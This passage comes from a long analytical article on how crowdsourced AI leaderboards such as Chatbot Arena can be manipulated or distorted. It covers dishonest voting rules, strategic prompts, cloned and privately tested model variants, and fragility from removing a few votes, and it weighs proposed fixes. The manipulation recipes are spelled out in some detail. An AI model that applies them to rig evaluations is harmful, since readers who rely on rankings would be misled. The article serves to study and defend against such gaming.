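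| 20,000 | 5 places | 10 places |
| 50,000 | 13 places | 22 places |

With 20,000 battles, voting on any pair raised the promoted model five or six places even when that model never appeared. So hiding a model from suspicious voters wouldn't fully protect the ranking.

The new method compares less favourably if one counts votes instead of battles. With 129 models drawn equally often, the promoted model appears in about 310 of 20,000 battles. Voting only in those battles gained it five places, while voting on any pair gained it ten but took up to 20,000 votes. Voting on any pair saves time, but it gives the site far more votes to examine.

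Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can be enough to raise a model's rank, but their published results by number of battles start at 5,000, and the six models ranked far down the list. On 22 better-known models, the average gain was about two places, compared with one for the manipulator who waited. One version of the attack raised an older GPT-4 model from 12th to fifth. No strategy moved GPT-4o-mini from fourth place.

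The researchers also tried a filter that discards a vote when past votes gave the losing model more than a 70% chance of winning. The manipulator still gained six or seven places. The filter would also distort honest results, because a model with just over a 70% chance of winning should lose nearly three honest battles in ten, and discarding those losses would make it look unbeatable. Among the top twenty models in November 2026, the filter would have discarded nothing, because the scores implied that the first-place model would beat the twentieth only 55.6% of the time.

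### Why extra models can change the order

Adding models can change a ranking even if every vote is honest. The reason lies in how a computer finds the Bradley-Terry scores. At the best fit, the number of wins that the formula predicts for each model equals the number it actually won:

wins of A = sum over all opponents of (battles with that opponent × P(A beats that opponent))

If every pair of models meets equally often, a model with more wins must get a higher strength, because predicted wins rise with strength. The ranking then follows each model's average win rate against all the other models on the list, and these averages change when the list changes.

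Voting theorists know this rule as the Borda count. In a Borda election with n candidates, each voter ranks them all, and a candidate gets n points for a first place, n − 1 for a second and so on. The candidates with the most points are, on average, the most likely to be preferred to another candidate. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the preferences of people with different tastes implicitly produces the same ordering. Fleisig and colleagues, who cite this result, therefore expected known ways of manipulating Borda elections to work on arenas.

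Suppose three models, A, B and C, have these admirers:

- 40% of voters prefer A to C and C to B.
- 30% prefer B to A and A to C.
- 30% prefer B to C and C to A.

B wins 60% of its battles against A and 60% against C, so its average is 60%. A wins 70% against C but only 40% against B, so its average is 55%. B ranks first, and deserves to, because 60% of voters like it best. Then someone enters identical copies of C.

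| Copies of C added | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Bradley-Terry result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 60% | B leads by 24 points |
| One | 60% | 60% | A and B are level |
| Two | 62.5% | 60% | A leads by 15 points |

Each copy adds an opponent that A beats 70% of the time and B beats only 60% of the time. Two copies raise A's score by 39 points relative to B's, which equals the gap between first and twentieth place in November 2026. No voter has changed their mind, and 60% of them still prefer B to A. More votes wouldn't correct this, because the win rates in the table are already exact.

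This can't happen if a single strength per model describes the voters correctly. In the example, B wins 60% against A and A wins 70% against C, so B would then beat C 78% of the time and gain more than A from each copy of C. B actually beats C only 60% of the time, because the 40% of voters who put A first like B least. The danger from extra entries therefore depends on how far real tastes depart from a single scale. They are bound to depart from it somewhat, because programmers, poets and lonely people want different things from a chatbot.

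### Three ways to move a model

Fleisig and colleagues tested the idea with three methods on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. In strategic voting, people vote dishonestly, including on pairs that don't involve the promoted model. In strategic prompting, they choose prompts that suit the promoted model and then vote honestly. In strategic nomination, someone enters copies of models that the promoted model beats easily but its rivals don't.

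| Method | What the researchers added | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, recalculating the scores each time | Up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Dishonest votes by a simple rule | Up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Chosen prompts | Up to 10,000 battles | 15 places |
| Extra models | Up to 10 copies of one model | 15 places |
| Extra models and chosen prompts together | Both of the above | 45 places |

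The simple voting rule is to vote for the promoted model if it appears and otherwise for the worse answer. The manipulator only has to recognise one model and doesn't need to calculate anything. The rule presumably works because votes for worse answers pull down the strong models that the promoted model has to pass. It brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the method that recalculates the scores.

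To test strategic prompting, the researchers found the language in which each model ranked highest and added copies of existing battles in that language. Adding Hungarian prompts raised Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and adding Scots prompts raised Phi-3-medium from 46th to 32nd. As few as 500 extra prompts changed the rankings.

These gains are probably too high. The researchers considered any language with at least 20 battles, and with so few, a model's best language may be one in which it was lucky. Copying those battles hundreds of times amplifies the effect of that luck, whereas new prompts from real Hungarian speakers would test the model again. Gains tended to be larger when the model's best language had fewer battles, which fits this explanation. But luck in rare languages can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also divided the prompts by whether they required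 complexity, creativity, specialist knowledge or mathematics, and choosing among these categories raised a model by up to 14 places.

Adding extra models usually raised a model's rank by one to seven places, and the best gains averaged 2.74 places. One model jumped from 19th to fourth. This required many more battles, because each copy brought its own. An average model in the data had about 3,600 battles, so ten copies of it would add some 36,000 to the original 100,000. Someone would also need to get the copies accepted, which depends on a site's entry rules. Developers can enter copies of their own models for similar reasons.

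The gain of 45 places, almost the whole length of the list, is an extreme case. Only nine of the 55 models gained more than ten places from the combined method. The method didn't include strategic voting, so dishonest votes might have increased the gains.

### Effects that nobody intends

A model's rank can also change when a laboratory enters or retires its own models for ordinary reasons. Fleisig and colleagues removed one family of models at a time and found that a family's presence moved some other models by up to four places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone pushed six models up by one to three places. Removing the same number of battles at random accounted for only some of these shifts.

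Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar test on 57,477 Arena votes covering 64 models. They removed the model whose absence would change the ranking most, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places. The models whose removal changed the ranking most were usually those that had been compared with the most other models, so retiring a popular old model can change how the rest are ranked.

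### Places, points and the size of the site

A gain of 15 places may be only a small gain in points. In November 2026, only 5 points separated twentieth from twenty-eighth place. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of models within 50 points above a model was among the best predictors of how far dishonest votes or extra entries could lift it. Crowding makes manipulation easier, but it also makes a model's rank less informative, since a reader loses little by choosing the twenty-eighth model over the twentieth. The harm is greatest near the top, where a small gain in points can bring a lot of publicity.

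Fleisig and colleagues ran their experiments on a small data set, not on the live ranking. The data set is similar in size to Arena's rankings for code and search, but the main text ranking has more than 5 million votes. They repeated the experiments with between a quarter and twice as many votes. Changing the same percentage of votes moved models about as far each time, so the number of votes a manipulator needs grows roughly in proportion to the total. Gains of two or three places took up to 2,000 votes in their data, which would become 100,000 in a ranking with 5 million.

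That estimate is probably too high for a new model. The researchers kept the same 55 models as they added votes, while Arena spreads its votes over about 300. An average model on Arena would have been in about 33,000 battles, which is nine times the experiment's average of 3,600 rather than fifty times. The leader in November 2026 had only 4,273 votes, close to the experiment's average. If the manipulator votes on the promoted model itself, that model's own total matters more than the site's. The estimate is more realistic for votes on other pairs, because older models have many honest votes and their scores are hard to shift.

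### Two votes out of 57,477

Some rankings are so close that removing a few votes can change them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues, from MIT and IBM, examined the same 57,477 votes as Oyarhoseini and colleagues and found that removing two votes swapped the first and second models, both preview versions of GPT-4.

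Trying every possible pair of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how strongly each vote pulls on the gap between two models. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the pull depends on how surprising the result was:

pull of a vote ∝ result − predicted chance of winning

A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If a leading model has a 90% chance of beating a weak one, a win raises its score by 0.1 units and a loss lowers it by 0.9, nine times as much. The method ranks all the votes by their estimated effect on the scores, removes those with the strongest effect, and then recalculates the scores exactly to confirm that the order has changed. This takes less than three minutes on a laptop for 50,000 votes. The method may miss smaller sets of votes that would also change the order, so the number it reports is an upper limit on how many must be removed.

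Both decisive votes were surprises of this kind. One of the GPT-4 versions had lost to Vicuna-13b, ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Without those two losses, it overtook the other version.

The same check on other rankings gave the results below. The last column uses ranks that allow ties and shows how many removals it took to change the set of models sharing first place.

| Ranking | Total votes or games | Removals that changed first place | Share of the total | Removals needed when ties are allowed |
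|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 29 |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 75 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 125 |
| WebDev Arena (web applications) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 160 |
| Search Arena (answers with web search) | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 25 |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% | 92 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | |

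The ranking from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written conversations that experts judged, was much harder to overturn than the others. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the experts and the questions are the likely reason. But MT-bench compared only six models, and a ranking of six may have a wider gap at the top. The basketball results favour this second explanation, because removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games changed the top team even though nobody votes on who wins a game. The researchers also found that close scores made a ranking easier to overturn. Careful judging could still help by widening the gap between models that really differ.

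Neither human voters nor LLM judges produced rankings that were consistently easier to change. On Chatbot Arena the human ranking was usually slightly easier to change, while on MT-bench it was the LLM judge's ranking.

### Why removing votes is not an attack

An outsider can't delete other people's votes, so these numbers are weak evidence of how easily someone could cheat. The researchers also chose which votes to remove after seeing all the results. Among tens of thousands of votes, some will always have a large effect on the scores in one direction, and removing a few of those can probably change the leader when the ranking is close. When Huang, Shen and colleagues instead removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, about 575 votes rather than two, the top model kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. On all the other rankings, the top model kept its place every time.

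Adding votes is closer to what a manipulator can do than removing them. On the 57,477 votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues changed which model ranked first by removing five votes, reversing three or adding nine. The MIT and IBM team found that removing two was enough, so such counts are upper limits on the number needed. In one version of the test, all nine added votes went to the model that the existing scores already favoured in that pairing, so none was an upset. But a visitor to Arena can't choose the pairing, and the researchers chose theirs using the full records.

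The experiment shows that the two leaders were practically tied. For a model with 4,000 battles, two losses change the score by a fraction of a point, while the margin of error is around 10 points, so the published order of the two GPT-4 versions carried almost no information. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, said in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the people behind such votes may have clicked on the wrong answer or not paid attention. They may also have been right, since even a weak model sometimes gives the better answer. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 about the two decisive votes, but its assessment was only that most users would have chosen differently.

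Deleting such votes as errors would overstate the leaders' strength, as would the filter on unlikely results. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are and giving confident votes more weight. That could reduce the influence of people who barely looked at the answers. But a manipulator would always claim to be certain, and so would many honest people who can't judge the facts.

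### Giving less weight to low-ranked models

Fleisig and colleagues propose changing the formula to make extra entries less useful. The change comes from a variant of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Places near the top then matter much more than places near the bottom, where the copies usually are. The Pacific state of Nauru elects its parliament this way, while Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count in some elections. According to research that Fleisig and colleagues cite, people have tried strategic voting and nomination in both countries, with much less success in Nauru.

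An arena's voters don't rank all the models, so the researchers adapted the idea. They rank the models by how many others each one beats head to head, and weight the wins of the model in place r by

weight = (1 − β) + β/r

When β is 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. When β is 1, the tenth model's wins count a tenth as much as the first model's. The weighted wins then go into the usual Bradley-Terry fit.

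In the example with copies of C, B beats every other model head to head, so it ranks first and its wins count in full. A ranks second, and with β at 0.75 each of its wins counts as 0.625 of a win. Before weighting, A's odds against C were 70 to 30, or 2.33, and B's were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Weighting lowers A's odds to 1.46 and leaves B's at 1.5, so another copy of C no longer helps A more than B. (The weight on C's own wins changes both odds by the same factor.)

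The researchers got these results for strategic nomination on the real votes. The last column converts their rank correlation into the share of pairs that the new formula orders differently before anyone has added a copy.

| β | Largest gain | Average of each model's best gain | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 0% |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.4% |
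| 0.5 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 2.7% |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 7.4% |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. It therefore prevents extreme jumps without making ordinary ones harder. A setting of 0.5 looks at least as good, because it cuts the largest gain by a third, slightly lowers the average gain, and disturbs the honest ranking half as much as 0.75 does. Full weighting is worse than 0.75 on every measure.

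The drawback is that votes no longer count equally. With β at 0.75, a win for the tenth-ranked model counts about a third as much as a win for the first-ranked. If the tenant prefers a letter from a little-known model, her vote has less influence than if she had preferred the leader's. This favours established models, and a developer with a good new one might reasonably object. The researchers tested the formula only against strategic nomination. It might also give dishonest votes for a leading model more influence, because it gives more weight to leading models' wins.

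### Balancing the prompts

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering strategic prompting by grouping prompts, for example by language, and giving each group equal weight. Ten thousand extra prompts in Hungarian would then make the Hungarian results more precise without increasing Hungarian's weight in the ranking. The researchers don't report a test of this idea.

Equal weights would give too much influence to votes in rarely used languages. If 40 languages shared 100,000 votes equally, each would have the influence of 2,500. In a language with only 20 votes, each vote would count 125 times as much as it does now, and a few friends who knew some Scots could affect the ranking more than thousands of English speakers. It would be safer to weight each language by its usual share of the site's prompts and hold that weight fixed for a while. A sudden wave of Hungarian prompts would still have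 little effect, and so would a handful of votes in Scots. But the ranking would be slow to reflect real changes in what people ask. Somebody would also have to choose the groups, and a manipulator could look for a kind of prompt that they don't separate, such as letters to landlords within English.

The researchers also sketch a formula that avoids fixed groups. It measures how similar the prompts and answers in different battles are, and each additional similar battle adds less to a model's score. This could catch clusters that nobody had thought to name. Like Liu and colleagues' method, it would also discount genuine requests that many people share. The formula may need a lot of computing power, and it is so far only theoretical.

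### Showing ties

The simplest fix is to let models share a rank when their margins of error overlap, as Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2024. In the fragility study, removing 2 votes was enough to change first place on Chatbot Arena without shared ranks, and removing 29 was enough with them. That is still only 0.05% of the votes, because a small change in score can move a model at the edge of the overlap into or out of the tie. On Search Arena the number fell from 61 to 25, apparently because it was easier to bring another model into the tie than to make the second model overtake the first. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower model had to end up above the higher one with no overlap between their margins. Using approximate margins, they found that this took on average about 13 times as many changes as swapping the two.

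Shared ranks would also make some manipulation pointless. With margins of about 10 points either way, every model within roughly 20 points of the November 2026 leader would have shared first place with it. A developer whose model was 5 points behind would gain nothing by closing the gap. But developers would have less to advertise, and a site that makes money from attention to its ranking may be reluctant to announce a tie for first place every week.

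Ties keep readers from being misled by differences that could be due to chance, but not by changes in which models are entered. In the example, adding two copies of C turns B's 24-point lead into a 15-point lead for A. With enough votes, the margins of error would shrink until A held first place alone, even though 60% of the voters would still prefer B.

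## Private testing, duplicate entries and the reward for luck

The two copies of C changed the ranking by giving A more opponents that it could beat. Copies of a developer's own model can help the developer simply because each copy gets its own score, chance makes some of the scores too high, and the developer can advertise the highest. This works even if every voter is honest and an excellent judge.

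A developer can exploit luck in the scores privately or publicly. It can test many variants under code names and release only the one that scores best, or it can put several near-identical models on the public list and let the one with the luckiest score represent it.

### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a developer privately tests 27 variants that are all equally good. When a model meets opponents of about its own strength, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the error due to chance) is roughly

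standard error = 347 / √(number of votes)

With 3,000 votes for each variant, the standard error of a score is 6.3 Arena points. The highest of 27 such scores will on average be 2.0 standard errors above the true score, so the best-scoring variant gains about 13 points by luck. In March 2026, 56 points separated the first model from the twentieth, or about 3 points per place, so 13 points equalled about four places. In November 2026, when scores were closer together, 13 points equalled about six places.

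The table gives the expected luck of the best variant for other numbers of variants and votes.

| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 12,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 3 | 9 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 7 points |

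The first few variants bring most of the benefit, since ten gain about three quarters as much from luck as 27 do. Singh and colleagues approximate the best of N variants as √(2 ln N) standard errors above the average, which would give 16 points for 27 variants. This approximation is meant for very large N and overstates the gain from luck at the numbers in the table.

### Luck and better variants

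In practice a developer's variants differ, because it has trained them on different data or with different settings. Testing then also helps it find a variant that people really do prefer. If s is the standard error and t is the standard deviation of the variants' true scores, the best of 27 is expected to score

2.0 × √(s² + t²)

points above the average variant. The share of this gain that is real, in the sense that it would survive any number of new votes, is t² / (s² + t²). The rest is luck. With 3,000 votes per variant, this gives:

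| Spread of the variants' true scores | Total gain from picking the best of 27 | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 points | 0 points | 13 points |
| 5 points | 16 points | 6 points | 10 points |
| 10 points | 24 points | 17 points | 7 points |
| 20 points | 42 points | 38 points | 4 points |

When the variants differ more, the developer gains more and luck accounts for a smaller share of the gain, because real differences increasingly determine which variant scores highest.

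A true score reflects both appeal and quality. If the winning variant is more useful, the developer has done ordinary product testing and users benefit. But variants of one model probably share most of their knowledge and may differ mainly in length, layout and tone. If so, the developer is mostly selecting for appeal, and style control would remove only some of the resulting gain in score.

### Counting the private variants

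Arena leaves private battles out of the data it releases, so Singh and colleagues looked for them on the site. Between January and March 2025, their script started about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total. It asked the models who they were, then asked an easy question, such as what the capital of England is, and voted for a tie. Arena discards votes cast after a model reveals its name, so the visits shouldn't have affected the ranking.

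The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main site to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found one from the start-up Reka and none from an academic laboratory. Meta had another 16 on the ranking for questions about images, for a total of 43. The researchers could not identify who had made 14 other models.

A model's own account of its origin is weak evidence. Some experimental models that belonged to Arena claimed to be ChatGPT or a Google model, and the researchers had to reassign them. A model that another company had built on Meta's Llama might also claim to come from Meta. Seven of the variants attributed to Meta, called unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, gave only 18 identifying answers between them, while one called kronus gave 73. But without those seven, Meta would still have had 20, twice as many as Google. (In the abstract of the conference version, Singh and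 colleagues attribute the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming it.)

The researchers also point to how quickly the lead changed hands in November 2024. A Gemini model took first place on the 14th, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on the 20th, and another Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. They think a developer could hardly take the lead twice in one week unless it had been testing several variants at once. That seems likely, but the dates don't show how many variants Google tested or how it chose between them.

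Singh and colleagues counted the private variants but had no access to their scores. The count shows that Meta could have picked a lucky winner, but not whether it chose its released model by Arena score or how many points it gained.

### A simulation and a live test

To estimate the possible gain, Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. The best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants, which doesn't match the full description.) If the scores were roughly normally distributed, the 50-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, only about 3 of the 50 points would then be luck. Most of the gain would come from finding a variant that voters really preferred, although the paper describes all of it as a bias in the ranking.

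In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could test several variants while the other could submit only one. This difference is unfair if only some developers know about private testing. But the simulation assumed that the second developer chose its entry without any guidance, and a real developer would at least use its own internal tests. The advantage of testing on Arena is therefore smaller than the simulation suggests, unless internal tests predict votes very badly.

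The live test included the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B that finished 17 points apart. If their margins of error were the usual 95% intervals, a gap at least that large would occur in about a quarter of such tests. A developer who kept the higher score would have gained 8.5 points over the average of the two.

The researchers also entered two variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. Both had been candidates for release, and each did slightly better than the other on some internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred the first variant. But the true difference is probably smaller than 38 points, because the higher-scoring variant is also more likely to have been lucky.

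### Arena's reply

Singh and colleagues called private testing of many variants an undisclosed policy. Arena replied that in March 2024 it had published rules for testing models before release. Those rules, from LMSYS, did allow a developer to test an unreleased model anonymously, receive the result privately and withdraw the model at any time. But they described the process for a single model, so a reader could easily have missed that a developer might test 27. Arena promised that a future policy would explicitly allow every developer to test several variants (Arena's response to the paper).

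The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena favoured some companies. According to The Decoder, Arena said that each developer decided how many variants to test and that it tried to meet every request within its capacity. Arena had no control over which developers asked. But the Cohere researchers say they learned of the practice only in late 2024, while discussing another complaint with Arena's organisers. If developers only hear about an option in conversation, well-connected companies will use it more, even if the site never turns anyone away.

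Arena responded to the charge that developers could retract bad scores by saying that it publishes the score of every tested model that its developer goes on to release (LMArena's statement). A developer therefore can't release a model and hide its score, but it can decline to release the other 26 variants, whose scores then stay private. Whether or not this counts as retraction, it is enough to let a developer pick a variant that scored well by luck.

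Arena also defended private testing itself. In a public statement quoted by The Decoder, it said that if testing helps developers build models that millions of people prefer, that is "a positive thing". This is a fair defence of score gains that come from real improvement, provided that what people prefer also serves them, but not of gains that come from luck, which help only the developer.

### Whether fresh votes remove the luck

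Arena had a separate answer about luck. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argued that the selection bias "vanishes rapidly" because a released model keeps collecting votes. New voters have no reason to repeat the errors that made one variant look best, so their votes pull its score back towards the true value. If the site adds them to the private votes, then roughly

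remaining luck = original luck × private votes / (private votes + fresh votes)

After 3,000 private votes, luck inflates the score of the top-scoring of 27 equally good variants by 13 points. About 6 of those points remain after 3,000 fresh votes and about 3 after 9,000. Hays and colleagues point out that if the site discards the private votes and uses only fresh ones, the expected inflation is zero from the start. The new score will have a wide margin of error at first, but it's as likely to be too low as too high.

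Arena was right that fresh votes remove the luck, but how "rapidly" they do so depends on how many arrive and on what the site does with the old ones. Before the audit, Arena listed a tested model after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of private testing. The launch-day score could therefore consist entirely of votes the developer had used to choose the model. With 2,000 votes for each of 27 equal variants, the chosen model's score would have been about 16 points too high on average, when the ranking was most useful for publicity.

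The "preliminary" label that LMArena (2025) puts on such scores warns careful readers, but a developer can still announce the rank.

### Models that leave the battles

New votes can correct a model's score only while the model still appears in battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models on the public list had almost stopped appearing, averaging ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Arena's code listed only 47 models as retired. The researchers call the 205 "silently deprecated" because Arena hadn't announced that it would stop showing most of them.

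Some retirements are unavoidable. A site with a limited number of daily votes can't keep testing every chatbot from 2023, and a company may stop running an old model. But the stated rule was vague. Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three developers offered something better at the same price or less. The rule didn't define a series or specify whose prices counted.

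Arena removed about 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones. The gap is modest, and most old models of every kind had dropped out. Private testing may have contributed, because Arena showed new models more often and counted private variants as new. Each variant Meta tested therefore took battles away from models already on the list.

When a model stops competing, any luck in its score stays there. Its absence can also distort other models' scores if users' requests change. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly of the first kind, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When D left halfway through, B kept its early wins against D and avoided the later losses. B and C ended up too high, and A and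 D too low.

Singh and colleagues also showed that the Bradley-Terry model becomes unreliable when removals split the models into groups that rarely or never meet. If no model in one group has faced a model in the other, the votes can't show how far apart the groups are. Both simulations show only what could go wrong. A swing from 90% to 20% is extreme, and retired models' old battles still help to connect the rest of the list. The researchers didn't show that Arena's records had split in this way.

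In its response, Arena promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones. Readers could then see which scores are out of date, but marking a model doesn't update its score.

### The rules in 2026

Arena (2026), a version of the policy from 30 April, lets a developer publish a preliminary score from private testing at launch under several conditions:

- The developer must make the model available to the public within two weeks of the score's release.
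- It must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release.
- If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the list until it has evaluated it again.

A July copy of the policy also requires the developer to give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days (Arena's policy page). The written confirmation deals with the kind of mismatch seen with Maverick.

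These conditions make it harder to advertise one model and release another, but they do much less to stop developers from choosing the luckiest of many variants. According to Arena's FAQ, developers still test as many variants as they need, and a code-named model's score becomes public only if the model meets both the developer's criteria for release and Arena's requirements.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to do more, by permanently publishing every variant's score and capping the number of variants, for example at three per developer at a time. With 3,000 votes per variant, a cap of three would cut the expected gain from luck from 13 points to about 5. But a developer could still test 27 variants in nine rounds of three, so the cap would have to cover the whole period before a launch. The paper's fuller recommendation does apply the limit to each launch.

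Publishing every score would let readers see that the winner was tested alongside 26 other variants that scored slightly lower. It would also reveal products that companies had decided not to release, and some developers might stop testing. A milder proposal in the same paper is to disclose only the number of variants tested. An outsider could then use the first table above to work out the most that luck was likely to have added to the winner's score, without learning anything about the variants. Disclosing the number seems a reasonable condition for being allowed to test in private.

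### Luck at the top of any list

Even if every developer entered only one model, the leader's score would tend to be too high, because the model in first place has probably been lucky. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured how much luck inflates the top score on static benchmarks. One of these was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks on which they compared 173 models. They repeatedly drew a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranked the models on it, and recorded how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded the same model's score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller samples, they estimated that the two leaders' tied score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high.

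That is enough to produce a false record. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. The researchers put 13 models in the leading group because the tasks couldn't reliably separate them. Across the 14 benchmarks they examined, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. They checked the method by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. On average, the correction reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

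If an arena's top ten models were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points (about right for the leader in November 2026), the first-placed model's score would be about 8 points too high on average.

Arenas have one advantage over public static benchmarks here. A developer can run a static benchmark on its own computers, try hundreds of variants and report the best result without anyone knowing how many it tried. In an arena, it needs the site's permission and thousands of visitor votes for each variant. The site knows how many variants each developer has tested, so it could limit or publish that number.

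### Clones on the public list

A developer can benefit from the same kind of luck without private testing by listing clones, which are copies or near-copies of one model under separate names. For example, it could publish several versions saved at slightly different points in the same training run. Hays and colleagues studied when this helps the developer. They assumed that every voter followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so unlimited votes would produce a perfect ranking. Their result doesn't depend on the differences in taste that made the copies of C effective.

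A clone gives its developer another draw of votes, and therefore another chance of a lucky score. It also adds an opponent for every other model, which can shift the scores in either direction. Hays and colleagues proved that the first effect outweighs the second, raising the developer's chance of coming first, when there are enough models and enough votes per pair. This holds provided the cloned model has some chance of winning and its developer isn't already certain to win.

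If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one of them enters six copies instead, it has six of the 15 entries and a 40% chance. More votes don't change these odds, because chance still decides which of the equal models comes first. When the models differ in quality, the extra copies gradually stop helping as votes accumulate.

A developer may care about having the best open-weight model, or the best one below a certain price, so a model with no chance of leading the whole list can still be worth cloning.

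The researchers then simulated cloning with Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026, which they treated as the models' true strengths. For each of Arena's larger rankings, they added one to five clones of a single model and simulated that ranking's average number of votes for each pair of models. Some models gained seven or more places from one clone. The largest gains occurred in the rankings for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, where each pair had no more than about 30 votes. The gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair.

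Models in crowded parts of a list gained the most places, while the best and worst models gained little. The simulation gave each clone as many votes per pair as any other model, but a real site would have to take those votes from its existing models. Many clones could make every model's score less certain, which would further increase the reward for cloning.

### You-Rank-We-Rank

An arena could try to ban clones, but it usually can't inspect a company's models, and a developer can alter a copy slightly so that it no longer looks like one. Hays and colleagues propose a rule that works without detecting clones. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, each developer has to rank its own models before seeing the votes. The site calculates scores as usual and then corrects them:

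corrected score = the lowest among the model's own score and the scores of all models its developer ranked above it

Suppose a developer enters two identical models, X and Y, and ranks X first. Both should score 1500 points, but by luck one scores 1510 and the other 1490.

| Who is lucky | Scores before correction | Scores after correction | Developer's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X 1510, Y 1490 | X 1510, Y 1490 | 1510 |
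| Y | X 1490, Y 1510 | X 1490, Y 1490 | 1490 |

Without the rule, the developer would have a model at 1510 in both cases. With the rule, the developer's best score is always X's score, which averages 1500, as it would if Y didn't exist. Since the models are identical, the developer can't know in advance which to put first.

Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, a developer can gain almost nothing by submitting anything other than one entry per distinct model. The gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair. A small gain remains possible because a clone still adds an opponent for the other models. In the simulations, cloning gave no advantage on average under this rule, although some models rose by up to about two places.

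If developers rank their models correctly, the rule also improves the ranking when nobody has entered a clone. It can't increase the largest error in any model's score, and it removes some orderings that the developer knows to be wrong. In the simulations, the rule often brought the list closer to the true order by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models.

The rule does more harm when a developer misjudges its own models. If it ranks X above Y, but voters prefer Y by 40 points, the rule pulls Y down to X's score, and more votes will not restore it. When the researchers added errors to the developers' rankings, You-Rank-We-Rank still gave more accurate lists than the current method in most cases. It lost this advantage only when the number of swaps was about equal to the number of models on the list. Private testing could help developers avoid such errors, as long as the site used new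 votes for the public score.

A developer may also have a reason to misreport the order of its models even when it knows which is stronger. Suppose it has a closed model that can't lead the overall list and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could lead the open-weight list. If it ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model will also lower the open model's score, so the developer does better to rank the open model first.

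Hays and colleagues offer a variant for each problem. One applies a developer's order only where the models' margins of error overlap, so that clear evidence from voters overrides a mistaken ranking. The other applies the correction separately within each published list, so the closed model can't affect the open-weight ranking. A developer that enters each model once then has no reason to lie about the order of its models. But the same two models could appear in opposite orders on different lists, which would confuse readers.

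The proofs for both variants assume that developers submit all models and rankings before voting starts, but Arena adds models throughout the year. A developer could enter a clone, see its score, then enter another ranked above it, and repeat this until one scored high by luck. Each new clone would be first in the developer's own ranking, so the rule would never lower its score. Arena could require developers to rank new models below old ones, but then an improved model could never score higher than the one it replaced.

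## Automatic scores trained on human votes

Each clone or private variant that a developer enters in an arena needs thousands of votes from visitors, which limits how many the developer can enter. A program that predicts the votes removes that limit. It also helps test whether human voters are what makes an arena hard to game, because a model can replace them while the prompts and scoring formula stay the same.

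### How AutoEval works

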